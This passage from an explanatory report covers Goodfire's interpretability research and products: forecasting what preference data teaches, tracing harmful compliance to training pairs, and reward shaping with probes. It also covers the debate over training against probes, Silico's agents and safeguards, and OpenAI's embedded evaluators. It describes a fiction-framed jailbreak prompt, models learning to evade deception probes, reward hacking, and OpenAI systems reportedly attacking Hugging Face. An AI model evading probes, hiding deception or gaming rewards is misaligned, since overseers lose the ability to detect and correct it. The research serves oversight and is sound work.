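the average score inside the group minus the average everywhere else. Suppose a cluster has four features for refusing requests. In one pair, the rejected response activates three of them and the chosen response none, so $u = -3/4$. If the average is −0.5 for requests framed as fiction and −0.1 elsewhere, then $\Delta = -0.4$, and DPO should make the model refuse fictional requests less often. Subtracting the outside average matters because chosen responses may be longer throughout the dataset, and so activate more features of every kind.

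A second version of the method starts from the prompts. It can distinguish a dataset that rewards refusing dangerous requests from one that rewards refusing harmless requests for advice, although both would increase refusals overall.

To test the forecasts, Bhalla and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Dolci and compared the features in its replies before and after DPO. The forecasts explained 90 percent of the variance in how much the clusters changed. The version based on prompts explained 58 percent. Its groups often contained only about 0.1 percent of the data, too little to change the model much.

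The test prompts behind the 90 percent figure came from Dolci itself, and the same kind of SAE features produced both the forecast and the measurement. The figure therefore shows only that training moved the features as expected on familiar prompts, not yet that the method can forecast what users will see. Tests of behaviour gave some independent support. The forecasts implied that Dolci would weaken Llama's safeguards, and the trained model did worse on public safety benchmarks. *Where do LLM values come from*, a paper by outside researchers working on the same problem, called Goodfire's work a good example of predicting the effects of post-training. Balsam says Goodfire has since repeated the work on much larger models, including Kimi K3.

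The method was most useful for finding behaviours that nobody would have tested. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a cluster of requests for stories in which characters pass gas in a pond and nearby fish die of the smell. The chosen responses told the story in detail while the rejected ones declined, and after DPO the model wrote such stories enthusiastically. Training on another cluster made the model flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire would have missed this with its general tests of flattery, which had shown almost no change.

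### Tracing behaviour to single examples

Each forecast comes from a group of pairs that a developer can read. Many of the pairs that weakened safeguards had jailbreak prompts written as fiction. One prompt describes a world called Cyberia with no ethics, casts the model as a rogue AI and asks it to find a dealer for an unnamed substance. The chosen response goes along with the request, while the rejected one refuses.

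Goodfire also traced a behaviour seen after training back to the preference pairs responsible. Its *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), starts with a fault in OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with certain harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words, but refused them without it.

Xiao and Aranguri took 150 such prompts and, for each, subtracted the average activation over the refusal from the average over the harmful reply. The mean of these differences, $b$, represents the change in behaviour. They did the same subtraction for every training pair, chosen minus rejected, to get a vector $v$, and ranked the pairs by

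$$\cos(b, v) = \frac{b \cdot v}{\lVert b \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

which is close to 1 when a pair pushes the model in the direction of the fault. In all of the top five pairs, the chosen response complied with a crude or explicit request that the rejected response had declined. They then changed the data, retrained the model and tested it on 120 new prompts:

| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Fall in harmful replies |
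|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Keep them, but swap chosen and rejected | 78% |
| Remove everything written by the four worst of the 20 models that generated the data | 84% |

Retraining gives stronger evidence than the ranking alone because it shows that the flagged pairs contributed to the fault. The crudest change worked best, so the probe was useful partly because it showed which sources to drop. Ranking all the pairs cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with an LLM judge. The probe also gave the largest reduction when Xiao and Aranguri removed many pairs, but the other two methods did better when the researchers removed only a few.

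### Changing the data or the reward

Once developers know which lesson they don't want, they can remove the pairs that teach it or leave the data alone and change the reward. In theory, the ideal result of preference training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model's probability of writing reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to its original behaviour. Reward shaping replaces $r$ with $r - \lambda s$, where $s$ is a probe's or feature's score for the unwanted concept and $\lambda$ is a strength chosen by the developer.

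Suppose two replies are equally good and equally likely before training, but one uses bold type and earns an extra point for it. With $\beta = 1$, training makes the bold reply $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. If its bold score is one point higher, $\lambda = 1$ cancels this advantage, and $\lambda = 2$ makes the bold reply about 2.7 times less likely than the other. Filtering can't reverse the advantage, because removing every pair that rewards bold type only stops training from favoring it.

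Balsam described the two methods as "two sides of the same mountain", with similar effects and similar off-target damage. That fits the results of Bhalla and colleagues, who tried to stop Llama from picking up one formatting habit at a time, such as bold type, tables or emojis. Reward shaping and removing individual tokens from the training signal worked best, usually with little loss of accuracy. But both often reduced other habits too, especially when a linear probe supplied the score, because a probe for bold type seems to have learned to detect fancy formatting in general. Using SAE features affected other habits less but also reduced the target habit less, probably because the SAE had split each habit among several features.

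Bhalla and colleagues tested how the methods affected safeguards in four Llama and Olmo models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Only reward shaping fairly consistently made the models refuse more harmful requests without also refusing more harmless ones, helped by its ability to push them beyond what the data taught. These models kept much of the accuracy they had gained from DPO.

Neither method reliably removed the narrow behaviours. Of the four that Bhalla and colleagues targeted, only invented web links on sensitive topics fell by a statistically significant amount, and even these remained more common than before DPO. They filtered one kind of questionable fan fiction out of the DPO data, but DPO still made the model more inclined to write it. Data from an earlier training stage contained a much larger set of similar stories, so the model may have already learned the genre, and other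 DPO pairs could have made it more likely to write such stories.

An independent test points to the same limit. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* reports that many broad behaviours in OLMo 3 7B came back even when the researchers trained it only on narrow slices of data, such as coding. Their best guess is that these behaviours come from the model's shift into the role of an assistant rather than from any small set of examples. Refusal was the main exception, so Goodfire's success in tracing lost refusals to particular pairs may not extend to most other traits.

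### The "most forbidden technique"

Goodfire's essay provoked an argument among AI safety researchers about whether anyone should train on internal signals at all. *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a question on the forum LessWrong, calls the practice an instance of "The Most Forbidden Technique". If training penalises a model whenever a deception probe activates, the model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest or by representing deception in a way the probe doesn't detect. The penalty falls to zero in both cases, but in the second the developer can no longer use the probe to detect the model's deception.

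The loss matters because many researchers want to keep interpretability out of training so that it can serve as a final check. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) calls this the strongest concern but argues for doing the research anyway. Nanda writes that developers already train on imperfect measures of behaviour, and that some goals, such as having a model act for the right reasons, are easier to specify using the model's internals. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is reliable enough yet to serve as the final check.

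Goodfire agrees that the simple version fails. Its main safeguard in *Features as Rewards* was to run the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed the replies written by the model in training. The probes did not measure the activations of the model in training, so that model could earn a higher reward only by writing different text.

The safeguard seems to have worked in that experiment. After training, Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on the new model's own activations, and the replies selected this way were about as successful as those selected using the frozen copy. They checked this on only one training run. The model could also still have found text that misled the frozen copy, so the reward included checks for legibility and relevance. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier than evading the probe in this case, but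 accept that more training might reverse that.

*RL-Obfuscation* (2025), however, found that a fixed probe detected less after a model had trained against it, although a retrained probe recovered. Goodfire saw a similar effect in one of its own experiments, in which Bhalla and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals by steering the model during DPO while it processed the chosen responses. The refusal vector had less effect on the trained model, and recalculating it from that model only partly helped. The researchers suggest that the data was still teaching the model to comply, so training pushed it to counteract the steering. They preserved the vector better by steering on the rejected responses instead, so that the added vector accounted for the refusals there. The experiment supports Goodfire's rule against fighting backprop, but it also shows that a reasonable-looking method can easily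 break it.

Nanda thinks the risk depends on how the probe is used in training. Letting gradients flow through a probe gives the model exact information about how to defeat it, while using the probe's score as a reward gives much less. Nanda worries most about retraining the probe periodically during training, because this could push the model towards activations that no probe can read. If the probe stays fixed, auditors can probably train a new one afterwards, as *RL-Obfuscation* did.

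Some commenters on Nanda's post were unconvinced. One guessed that rewards might be worse than gradients, because a model trained without access to the probe's details may learn to evade many probes at once. Another objected to the burden of proof, predicting that AI companies will adopt any useful technique until someone shows that it hides bad behaviour.

McGrath's other proposal is to train with one set of tools and test with another. Tools used in training have to use little compute, so SAEs would suit that stage. Slower methods, such as models that answer questions about activations, could then examine the finished model. But McGrath notes that the most successful tools share assumptions about how models represent concepts, so training against one might damage several. One reply in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* objects more broadly that selection pressure will move into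 the parts of the model that nobody understands. McGrath calls all the proposed solutions hypothetical and wants extensive testing before anyone uses them to train a frontier model.

By August, Balsam was reporting that models evaded the probe in some experiments but not in others. He suggested that probes might keep working under DPO but not under long reinforcement learning. He still opposed a general ban, because he saw no plausible way to align AI without shaping its training.

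Goodfire's hallucination experiment was a fairly easy case. The model could earn the reward by admitting or fixing a mistake, and nothing in the task rewarded hiding one. A harder test would use a behaviour that the rest of training rewards, such as cheating on a task without getting caught, and then check the model with a tool that was not used in training. Nanda lists as an open question whether such tools would still work.

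## Silico and the sale of automated interpretability research, 2026

Silico, which Goodfire opened for early access in April 2026, uses AI agents to run most of the experiments involved in studying a customer's model. Predicting what a dataset will teach a model, or building a probe whose output can be used as a reward, takes a long series of experiments on that particular model, and companies previously needed Goodfire's researchers to do this work. Silico users connect their own model, ask a question about it and receive research in response, whereas Ember customers searched a ready-made list of features for one of two Llama models.

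Goodfire used agents for its own interpretability research before selling them. *You and Your Research Agent*, which it published in October 2025, describes several months of this work and explains how running experiments differs from writing software. The company also released a basic version of its most useful tool, which lets an agent work in a Jupyter notebook, a document that combines code with its output. Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution, in an interview that accompanied Silico's full launch in August 2026, that agents had sped up Goodfire's research so much that it decided to sell them.

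### From a question to a result

A user uploads a model, or connects Silico to one on their own computers, and asks a question in plain English. According to AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools*, a company profile checked in August 2026, Silico then plans experiments, spreads the work over several computing nodes, monitors it and returns results that the user can inspect. The profile lists probes, SAEs, causal analysis (changing part of a model to see what depends on it) and data attribution (tracing a behaviour to training examples) among its methods.

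Several agents share the work of splitting the question into parts, testing possible answers, looking for faults in their own hypotheses and combining those that remain. A user can leave them running for a day or two, then open any finding and read the code that produced it. Balsam compares the user to a senior scientist with a hundred graduate students.

A general coding agent such as Claude Code could attempt the same experiments. Balsam says Silico has an advantage partly because Goodfire has already solved the engineering problems of very large models, and partly because of what he calls research taste. Goodfire's researchers wrote the agents' instructions by hand, including which experiments are worth trying and how to check them. Users report that Silico has much better judgement than other tools, but Goodfire has not yet quantified the difference.

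Balsam also warns that a brilliant agent can miss one detail that invalidates everything after it. The link from each result to its code helps catch such errors only if somebody reads the code and knows what to look for, and Balsam named debugging as the skill researchers should now develop. The $1,000 subscription is therefore most useful to people who could have done some of the research themselves.

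The agents run only on closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A Silico customer can use Claude to inspect the internals of an open-weight Chinese model, but can't inspect Claude's own internals because its weights aren't available.

### A project on introspection

One of the projects users have shared is by Cameron Berg, who had earlier studied language models' claims about conscious experience. Berg wanted to know whether a model can report on a concept that someone has put into its activations.

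The experiment uses steering to test self-knowledge. It adds a concept to the model's activations, then asks the model whether anything has been injected and what it was. The models apparently could not tell whether there had been an injection, but they could accurately name the concept when asked what it was.

Steering a model towards "volcano" makes it more likely to write "volcano", so a steered model that has to name a concept may give the right answer without noticing anything about its own state. Steering doesn't help in this way with the yes-or-no question, because a higher score for "volcano" doesn't favour "yes" over "no". One way to test this explanation would be to steer the model in the same way and ask it to name any noun. If "volcano" came up just as often, the accurate answers would be no evidence of introspection.

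Silico makes a follow-up like this fairly easy because users can copy (or "fork") a shared project and change it. Someone who doubted Berg's result could fork the finished experiment and add the missing comparison.

### Editing a model

Two examples of edits accompanied the early-access launch. One involved a neuron tied to moral dilemmas in Qwen 3, an open-weight model from Alibaba. In nine of ten trials, the other flipped a model's answer to a question about disclosing deception.

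Neurons are convenient to edit. If a neuron's output is $\phi$ and the fixed vector it writes to the residual stream is $w$, then strengthening it by a factor $\alpha$ can be done in two equivalent ways:

$$(\alpha\phi)\,w = \phi\,(\alpha w)$$

The left side represents steering, which multiplies the neuron's output every time the model runs and so needs special inference code. The right side multiplies the stored weights once, so the edited model runs on ordinary software and the customer can keep it.

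The deception result is hard to interpret. Nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. An edit that made the model recommend disclosure in every situation, even when it would breach someone's privacy, would also pass this test. A sentence in the prompt might have flipped the answer just as often. Earlier demonstrations of steering left the same gaps.

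Changing a single neuron is also unlikely to be enough for many corrections. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

In a more practical example, a Silico user's reinforcement learning run had collapsed. The model began nearly every answer with the same token, a serious problem because reinforcement learning needs varied attempts to choose between. The user found the cause of the repetition and removed it by editing the weights. This made the answers varied again, and the user did not have to repeat the run.

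Goodfire introduced Silico with the line "Build AI models the way you write software", which promises much more than repairs. Leonard Bereska, an interpretability researcher at the University of Amsterdam, responded that Silico adds "precision to the alchemy". The remark implies that Silico's edits are more exact than retraining a model and hoping it works, but that this does not make the process engineering.

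Balsam compares a model to a badly organised old codebase, in which some modules interact when they shouldn't and others don't when they should. Researchers have become fairly good at separating a model into parts, but in his view, putting the parts back together in a better order is still mostly unsolved. Nobody can yet reliably work out what else in a model depends on a given neuron, as a programmer usually can for a line of ordinary software.

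### Other uses

Besides Berg, The Cognitive Revolution names Baseten and Prime Intellect. Baseten, which runs models for other businesses, has been trying to shrink the KV cache, the stored intermediate results that save a model from recomputing earlier tokens. Prime Intellect has been automating post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. Silico connects to Tinker, a Thinking Machines Lab training service suited to this kind of work.

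Balsam describes Silico as a general tool for machine-learning research, and its first named business users seem to have treated it as one, since neither project centers on finding a feature and amplifying it. This broader use widens Silico's market, but it also means Silico competes with every other research agent as well as with interpretability tools.

Goodfire held a one-day hackathon in which its staff used Silico. Balsam said they produced leading classifiers for spotting biological risks in protein models and an audio model that was the best for its size. One employee invented a new method for extracting features. Goodfire has also used Silico to steer a protein generator towards proteins that bind better to a target, and to remove half the parameters of some robotics and biology models without reducing performance. Balsam called some of these results niche and gave no figures for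 them. The results also came from people who knew the tool and the subject better than customers would.

### What a subscription buys

Silico costs $1,000 a month per seat, with the first two months half price at launch. The fee includes a pool of credits, refreshed weekly, for the agents' tokens or GPU time. In August, the credits covered five to ten autonomous experiments a week, depending on their size, or about $23 to $46 per experiment at full price. Balsam hoped to reach ten to twenty a week within a month or two.

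Customers who connect their own computers pay nothing extra for computing. This could matter more than the subscription price to anyone studying a large model, since a big experiment on rented GPUs would use up the credits quickly. Goodfire also offers grants to researchers in AI safety and the life sciences.

Balsam said that Goodfire was not making significant money at this price. The company still sends its own researchers to work with large customers, on projects that can cost $1 million or more. That amount would pay for one Silico seat for 83 years, so the subscription reaches a very different group of buyers. Balsam expects Goodfire to keep selling both, on the grounds that better agents need more skilled people to direct them and that Goodfire's staff are the most skilled at this work.

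Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* let customers keep ownership of their models and "workflow data", which covers prompts, the agents' actions and the results. But customers give Goodfire a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use the workflow data, including for training and improving the product. Goodfire may not use this data in a way that identifies the customer or reveals confidential information, and it may use customers' models only to provide the service.

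This distinction gives a company with a private model less protection than it seems to, because a good interpretability result describes what is inside the model. The company would have to rely on the confidentiality clause or negotiate an order form, which overrides the standard terms. The terms also allow extra charges for usage above the allotment and cap Goodfire's liability at the previous twelve months' fees, which is $12,000 for one seat at the full price.

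Goodfire does not appear to have announced a new price since August, but it has changed how it presents Silico. In mid-September, the menu above Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) had a pricing link and listed versions of Silico for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. By 10 November, when Tigges and colleagues published their neuron paper, Goodfire had removed the pricing link and the robotics version from its site's menu, where it now invited visitors to talk to the team. Goodfire may be steering buyers back towards larger, negotiated contracts, though a redesigned menu is weak evidence of that.

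### Safeguards

An agent that can run experiments on a GPU cluster for two days could also help someone strip the safety training from a powerful model. Anthropic and OpenAI restrict the models that drive the agents, and Goodfire adds LLM judges and activation monitors. Balsam declined to explain all of the safeguards because that would make them easier to get around.

The rules depend on both the size of the model and the request. Balsam sees no harm in letting a user remove the refusal direction from an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model. He would not allow the same edit on a highly capable agent with trillions of parameters. Users who want to do cybersecurity work have to speak to Goodfire first.

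Ember's filter removed individual features for harmful content, which was possible because Goodfire supplied the whole list of features. Silico's users can bring any model and look for any direction in it, so Goodfire has to judge what a project is for. Balsam thinks building the guardrails is easier than knowing when to apply them without blocking legitimate research.

### Reading a trillion-parameter model

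Silico's advantage over a general coding agent depends heavily on its ability to work with very large models. In February 2026, Goodfire published an engineering post, *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, on harvesting activations from a trillion-parameter model.

Kimi K2, the model Bissell steered that month, shows why this is hard. At one byte per parameter, its weights take up about a terabyte. A common data-centre GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need at least 13 GPUs, and a server typically holds eight. Llama 3.1 8B fits easily on one.

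Kimi K2 is also a mixture of experts. Most of its layers have 384 separate MLPs, called experts, and send each token to eight of them, plus one more that every token uses. The experts sit on different GPUs, so the computation for each token is spread over several machines and takes a different path from that of the next token. Software that collects neuron outputs has to record them on the right machine and track which token they belong to. If it makes the other GPUs wait, the whole system slows down.

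Storage grows much less than one might expect. Each of Kimi K2's activations has 7,168 numbers, against about 4,000 for Llama 3.1 8B, although the model has some 125 times as many parameters. At two bytes per number, the activations at one layer for 4 billion tokens would fill

$$4 \times 10^9 \times 7{,}168 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 57 \text{ terabytes}$$

compared with 33 terabytes for the smaller model. Saving all 61 layers would take about 3,500 terabytes, so a research team has to choose a few layers in advance or analyse the activations as they appear and throw them away.

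If the system processes 100,000 tokens a second, the full 4 billion tokens take about 11 hours. One layer would produce 1.4 gigabytes of activations a second, which fast disks can handle, while all the layers together would produce 87 gigabytes a second. The main expense is therefore running the model, which explains why Goodfire can offer the analysis at no extra charge on a customer's cluster but not on Goodfire's own.

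By August, Goodfire had used this infrastructure to train cybersecurity guardrails on Kimi K3, which has about 2.8 trillion parameters.

### Features with more than one dimension

Ember could not work without its SAE, because every search, edit and condition referred to an entry in the SAE's dictionary. In Silico, an SAE is one of several tools. Goodfire's research had also been moving away from reliance on SAEs all year. The company used plain probes for genetic predictions, materials search and hallucination rewards, and in September it used probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by cheating on its task.

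Balsam doesn't expect any single tool to replace the SAE. He thinks the residual stream, MLP blocks and attention blocks will probably each need their own tool.

For the residual stream, his candidate is the *block-sparse featurizer*, which Goodfire presented in July 2026. Where an SAE gives each feature only a strength, a block-sparse featurizer gives it a short list of numbers, so that it can have a position as well:

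$$\hat{x} = \sum_g D_g\, z_g + b$$

Here $z_g$ is the list for feature $g$, $D_g$ holds one direction for each number in the list, and $b$ is a bias. For any token, nearly all the lists are zero. If each list has length one, this is an ordinary SAE decoder.

Balsam's circle of weekdays, with Monday at (1, 0) and Friday at about (−0.90, −0.43), shows what the change achieves. An SAE's feature values can't be negative, so covering the circle with the two axes takes four features, one for each direction along each axis. Its sparsity loss adds up their values:

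| Day | SAE penalty | Block penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 + 0 = 1 | √(1² + 0²) = 1 |
| Friday | 0.90 + 0.43 = 1.33 | √(0.90² + 0.43²) ≈ 1 |

The SAE can reduce Friday's penalty by creating a separate feature that points at Friday, and it can do the same for the other days, which splits the circle into separate days. A standard way to train for block sparsity is to penalise the length of each list instead. Every point on the circle then gets the same penalty, so splitting the circle doesn't reduce it.

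Goodfire's clearest examples come from image models. One feature for rabbits represents the ears in one part of its space and the face in another. In a video of a walking wolf, the activations within a single feature shift back and forth as the animal moves, apparently because the model tracks the wolf's body parts and their positions in three dimensions.

Researchers could already find such shapes if they knew where to look. For emotions, they have the model write happy text, sad text and so on, average the activations for each emotion, and fit a curve through the averages. Goodfire reports that the curve resembles a wheel psychologists use to arrange emotions by how pleasant and how intense they are. It found the wheel in almost every language model it tried, most strongly in text the assistant was writing. But researchers have to guess beforehand that emotions belong together. A block-sparse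 featurizer keeps the main advantage of an SAE, which is that it doesn't require such guesses. Goodfire checks new featurizers partly by whether they rediscover structures it has already found by hand, such as those models use for arithmetic.

It is not yet clear whether the new features would do better than SAEs at steering or detection on a test like AxBench. They would also be harder to put in a product like Ember. A customer can turn "sarcasm" up with a slider, but a three-dimensional feature needs something more like a map with labeled regions.

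For attention, Balsam favours *parameter decomposition*, which splits the model's weights into components rather than its activations into features. The idea is that only a small share of the weights matters for any one prediction. Goodfire made a model forget German but keep Dutch by decomposing it and then training only selected components. This is a demanding example because the two languages are closely related, though Balsam did not say how much of either survived.

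### Neurons as they are

Goodfire now argues that no extra tool is necessary for the MLP blocks. Cammarata's October essay revisits the evidence that turned researchers away from neurons, much of it from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. The network's most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and it became the standard example of a neuron that responds to two unrelated things. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks the neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

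The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed to contain almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools for inspecting it. After ordinary improvements of the kind later networks adopted, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. This is surprising because superposition should have predicted that a network with no more neurons and just as much to learn would have just as many features sharing neurons.

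Some of the earlier preference for SAEs in language models also came from where researchers measured neurons. Many comparisons used the MLP's output as the neuron baseline, which is measured after the block has summed its neurons' contributions. Neurons look much sparser when each is measured before this sum.

In their November paper, Tigges and colleagues made the essay's claim about language models testable. They showed that a model can do without most of its weak neuron activations. They also studied the small circuit around each neuron, meaning the parts of the model that make it fire and the parts it affects. They grouped these circuits into modes. Most neurons had only one, but a neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. AI agents wrote the descriptions, and the tests included predicting how strongly a neuron would fire and writing new text to activate it.

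If this holds up, Goodfire would not have to train a dictionary for every new model, which is one of the largest costs of offering such a service. Silico's agents could start describing neurons the day a model's weights came out. Transluce had built Monitor on much the same assumption two years earlier. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that the essay drew interest from Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, during talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

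Newsroom America, summarising an MIT Technology Review article, quotes three other researchers who were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public too optimistic a view of the field, which Hilton estimates has explained less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the top models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture.

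The November paper, published after Potts's remark, answers part of it with measurements. Hilton's objection holds up better, because both figures could be true at once. Knowing what each neuron does does not necessarily explain a model's behaviour, most of which depends on huge numbers of neurons acting together. Cammarata accepts that how much those combinations matter is still an open question, and says that some readers have taken the claims too far. Even the optimistic estimate leaves a lot unexplained. If 10 percent of the neuron poles in a model like Llama 3.1 8B had no single main function, that would be more than 90,000 poles.

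The blogger testingthewaters points out that a description of a neuron is only as good as the texts it is based on. This problem matters more to customers, because people mostly want interpretability for situations that nobody anticipated. The blogger asks for tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on rare tokens known to cause strange behaviour, and on jailbreaks, and proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than just reading the prompt does. Balsam thinks jailbreaks lead a model step by step into activations it seldom produces. If he is right, they would be an especially hard case, because descriptions based on ordinary text would be least reliable there.

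## How commercial incentives and open research tools affected each other

Goodfire relied on open work from the start. Anyone could download Meta's Llama weights and the million chatbot conversations on which Goodfire trained its SAEs. Goodfire's first SAE design came from Anthropic's papers. The two SAEs behind Ember started from a research update that Anthropic published in April 2024, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

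Goodfire's later work depended just as heavily on open releases. It could test its predictions of what models would learn from training data because Ai2 had published the preference pairs used to train its Olmo models. Silico's users also need model weights, so those who haven't trained their own model depend on developers such as Meta or Alibaba releasing theirs.

### What Goodfire gave back

Goodfire released both of Ember's SAEs for free 18 days after it opened the service. They are on Neuronpedia and on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The SAE for the 8B model reads layer 19, as the one in the 2024 preview did, and averages 91 active features per token. Before the release, Goodfire tested how well both SAEs could steer the models. It steered them to sound melancholy, anxious or like a pirate while responding to greetings, factual questions and requests for creative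 writing, and had Claude score the replies from 0 to 10. Goodfire did not publish the scores with the release.

Goodfire gave away its dictionaries less than three weeks after it started selling access to them, so it must have expected to make its money some other way. At that point it was selling convenience, since Ember's customers didn't have to run a 70-billion-parameter model or write steering code. The release was also good marketing, because its example notebooks ran through Ember and Goodfire invited organisations that wanted to understand their own models to get in touch.

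Goodfire says it has published nearly all of its research since then. In Silico, it sells the agents' prompts, their "skills" (written instructions for particular kinds of task) and the infrastructure that runs experiments on large models. Users can see the code behind each finding, so they can check it without learning how to build a similar product. It is unclear whether they can also read the instructions that tell the agents which experiments are worth trying.

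### Research that ran on Ember

Academic work also depended on Ember. Cameron Berg, who later studied introspection with Silico, had used Ember's API for a 2025 paper with colleagues on language models' reports of conscious experience. They steered features related to deception and role-play in Llama 3.3 70B. The model claimed to have experiences more often when they turned these features down and less often when they turned them up. Many people would have guessed the opposite, that a model claiming to be conscious is playing a role, so other researchers have good reason to check the result. Sprejer and colleagues also needed the API to compare Auto Steer with prompting.

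Thanks to the open release, researchers can in principle repeat Berg's steering without Goodfire. If Ember's scale worked like the preview's, an edit to one feature was

$$x' = x + s\,m_i\,d_i$$

where $s$ is the strength the user typed in, $m_i$ is the highest value of feature $i$ in Goodfire's text and $d_i$ is the feature's direction. The released SAE supplies $d_i$, and a careful paper will have recorded $s$ and the feature's number in the dictionary.

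The term $m_i$ is awkward because it depends on the text used to measure it. Suppose a feature reached 12 in Goodfire's text but only 9 in a second team's text. At a strength of 0.6, Ember would have added 7.2 times the direction, while the second team would add 5.4 times, equivalent to 0.45 on Ember's scale. If the feature behaved like Goodfire's pirate feature, which took full effect at about 0.5, the second team would see only a few signs of the behaviour and might report that the original result had failed to replicate. Testing a range of strengths would avoid this but require more runs.

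Llama 3.3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it needs at least two common data-centre GPUs. A well-equipped laboratory can meet this requirement, but Ember's appeal was that a student with an account could do the same experiment for under a dollar per million tokens at the beta price.

The Auto Steer comparison is harder to repeat, because the released SAEs don't include the software that chose the edits. If Sprejer and colleagues kept the edits that Auto Steer returned, other researchers could apply them, check the loss of accuracy and try weaker versions, but they couldn't tell from them what Auto Steer would have chosen for a new behaviour or a different model.

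Work on a closed model is much harder to reproduce. Outsiders can't repeat Golden Gate Claude at all, because Anthropic never released Claude 3 Sonnet's weights. Ember was in between, because its users lost the service but kept the parts needed to rebuild most of what they had done with it.

### Investors and a possible sale

Goodfire's main funding came from venture investors. It raised $50 million in 2025, less than a year after its founding, in a round led by Menlo Ventures. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work on AI safety organisations, the round included Anthropic's first direct investment in another company. The same source reports that the number of tokens Ember processed had tripled every month since launch, but without a starting figure, that growth rate is not enough to tell much about Ember's income.

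Goodfire's next round, in February 2026, raised $150 million and valued the company at $1.25 billion. Goodfire withdrew the API that month. There is no evidence that investors asked for this, but a rough calculation shows why a company of that value might lose interest in selling tokens. A customer using Ember's 70B model around the clock at the standard limit would have paid about $49,000 a year, so Goodfire would have needed more than 1,000 such customers to earn $50 million a year. Fifty research contracts at $1 million each would bring in the same amount, and some of Goodfire's projects cost at least $1 million.

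The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI's leaders, including Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times while OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches in the summer of 2026. The acquisition price under consideration was more than four times Goodfire's February valuation.

According to a second-hand account by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Goodfire declined a sale because it thought it could be more valuable without one. "More valuable" could mean more useful to the world or worth more money, and either might have satisfied the investors who had just bought shares at a $1.25 billion valuation.

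If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, few other AI developers would have uploaded private models to Silico, so it might have lost much of its market or become an internal tool. Anyone with a copy of the SAEs that Goodfire had already released could still have used them.

Goodfire is an independent company, but it has ties to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic owns part of it, and both developers supply the closed models that run Silico's agents. Goodfire therefore takes the same risk its API customers took, that a provider may change or withdraw a service. Its researchers have also been working on OpenAI's training runs since November 2026.

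### Goodfire and Transluce inside OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Anthropic had made a similar commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. It described their purpose as independent evaluation of the company's models, safeguards and monitoring, a description that fits Goodfire poorly.

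| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Monitoring and debugging training runs, and alignment | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking |
| Material | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's platform | Selected tests, transcripts, raw chains of thought and safety documents |
| Main audience | OpenAI's researchers | The public and OpenAI |
| Payment from OpenAI | Unclear | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
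| Publication | Findings "as the collaboration progresses" | A report, with restrictions |

OpenAI's researchers are meant to use Goodfire's findings to make safety improvements. Mowshowitz wrote that this "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI", though he welcomed the extra help with interpretability and called all four organisations good choices. The comparison is apt whether or not Goodfire is paid, because it did the same sort of work for its unnamed robotics customer.

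It makes sense to tell the developer first, because if a training run is going wrong, the people running it can act on a warning within hours. A public report months later would come too late to save the run. But work done mainly for a developer's own staff gives the public much less than an assessment would. Goodfire also had reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, which had recently considered buying it and could become a very large customer. If Goodfire published a harsh finding about OpenAI, however, readers might wonder whether Anthropic, a Goodfire shareholder and OpenAI's main rival, had influenced it. These interests don't show that Goodfire would slant its results, but they make it more important that outsiders can see the evidence.

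METR's assignment is a useful comparison because it also concerns training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets the priorities within the agreed access.

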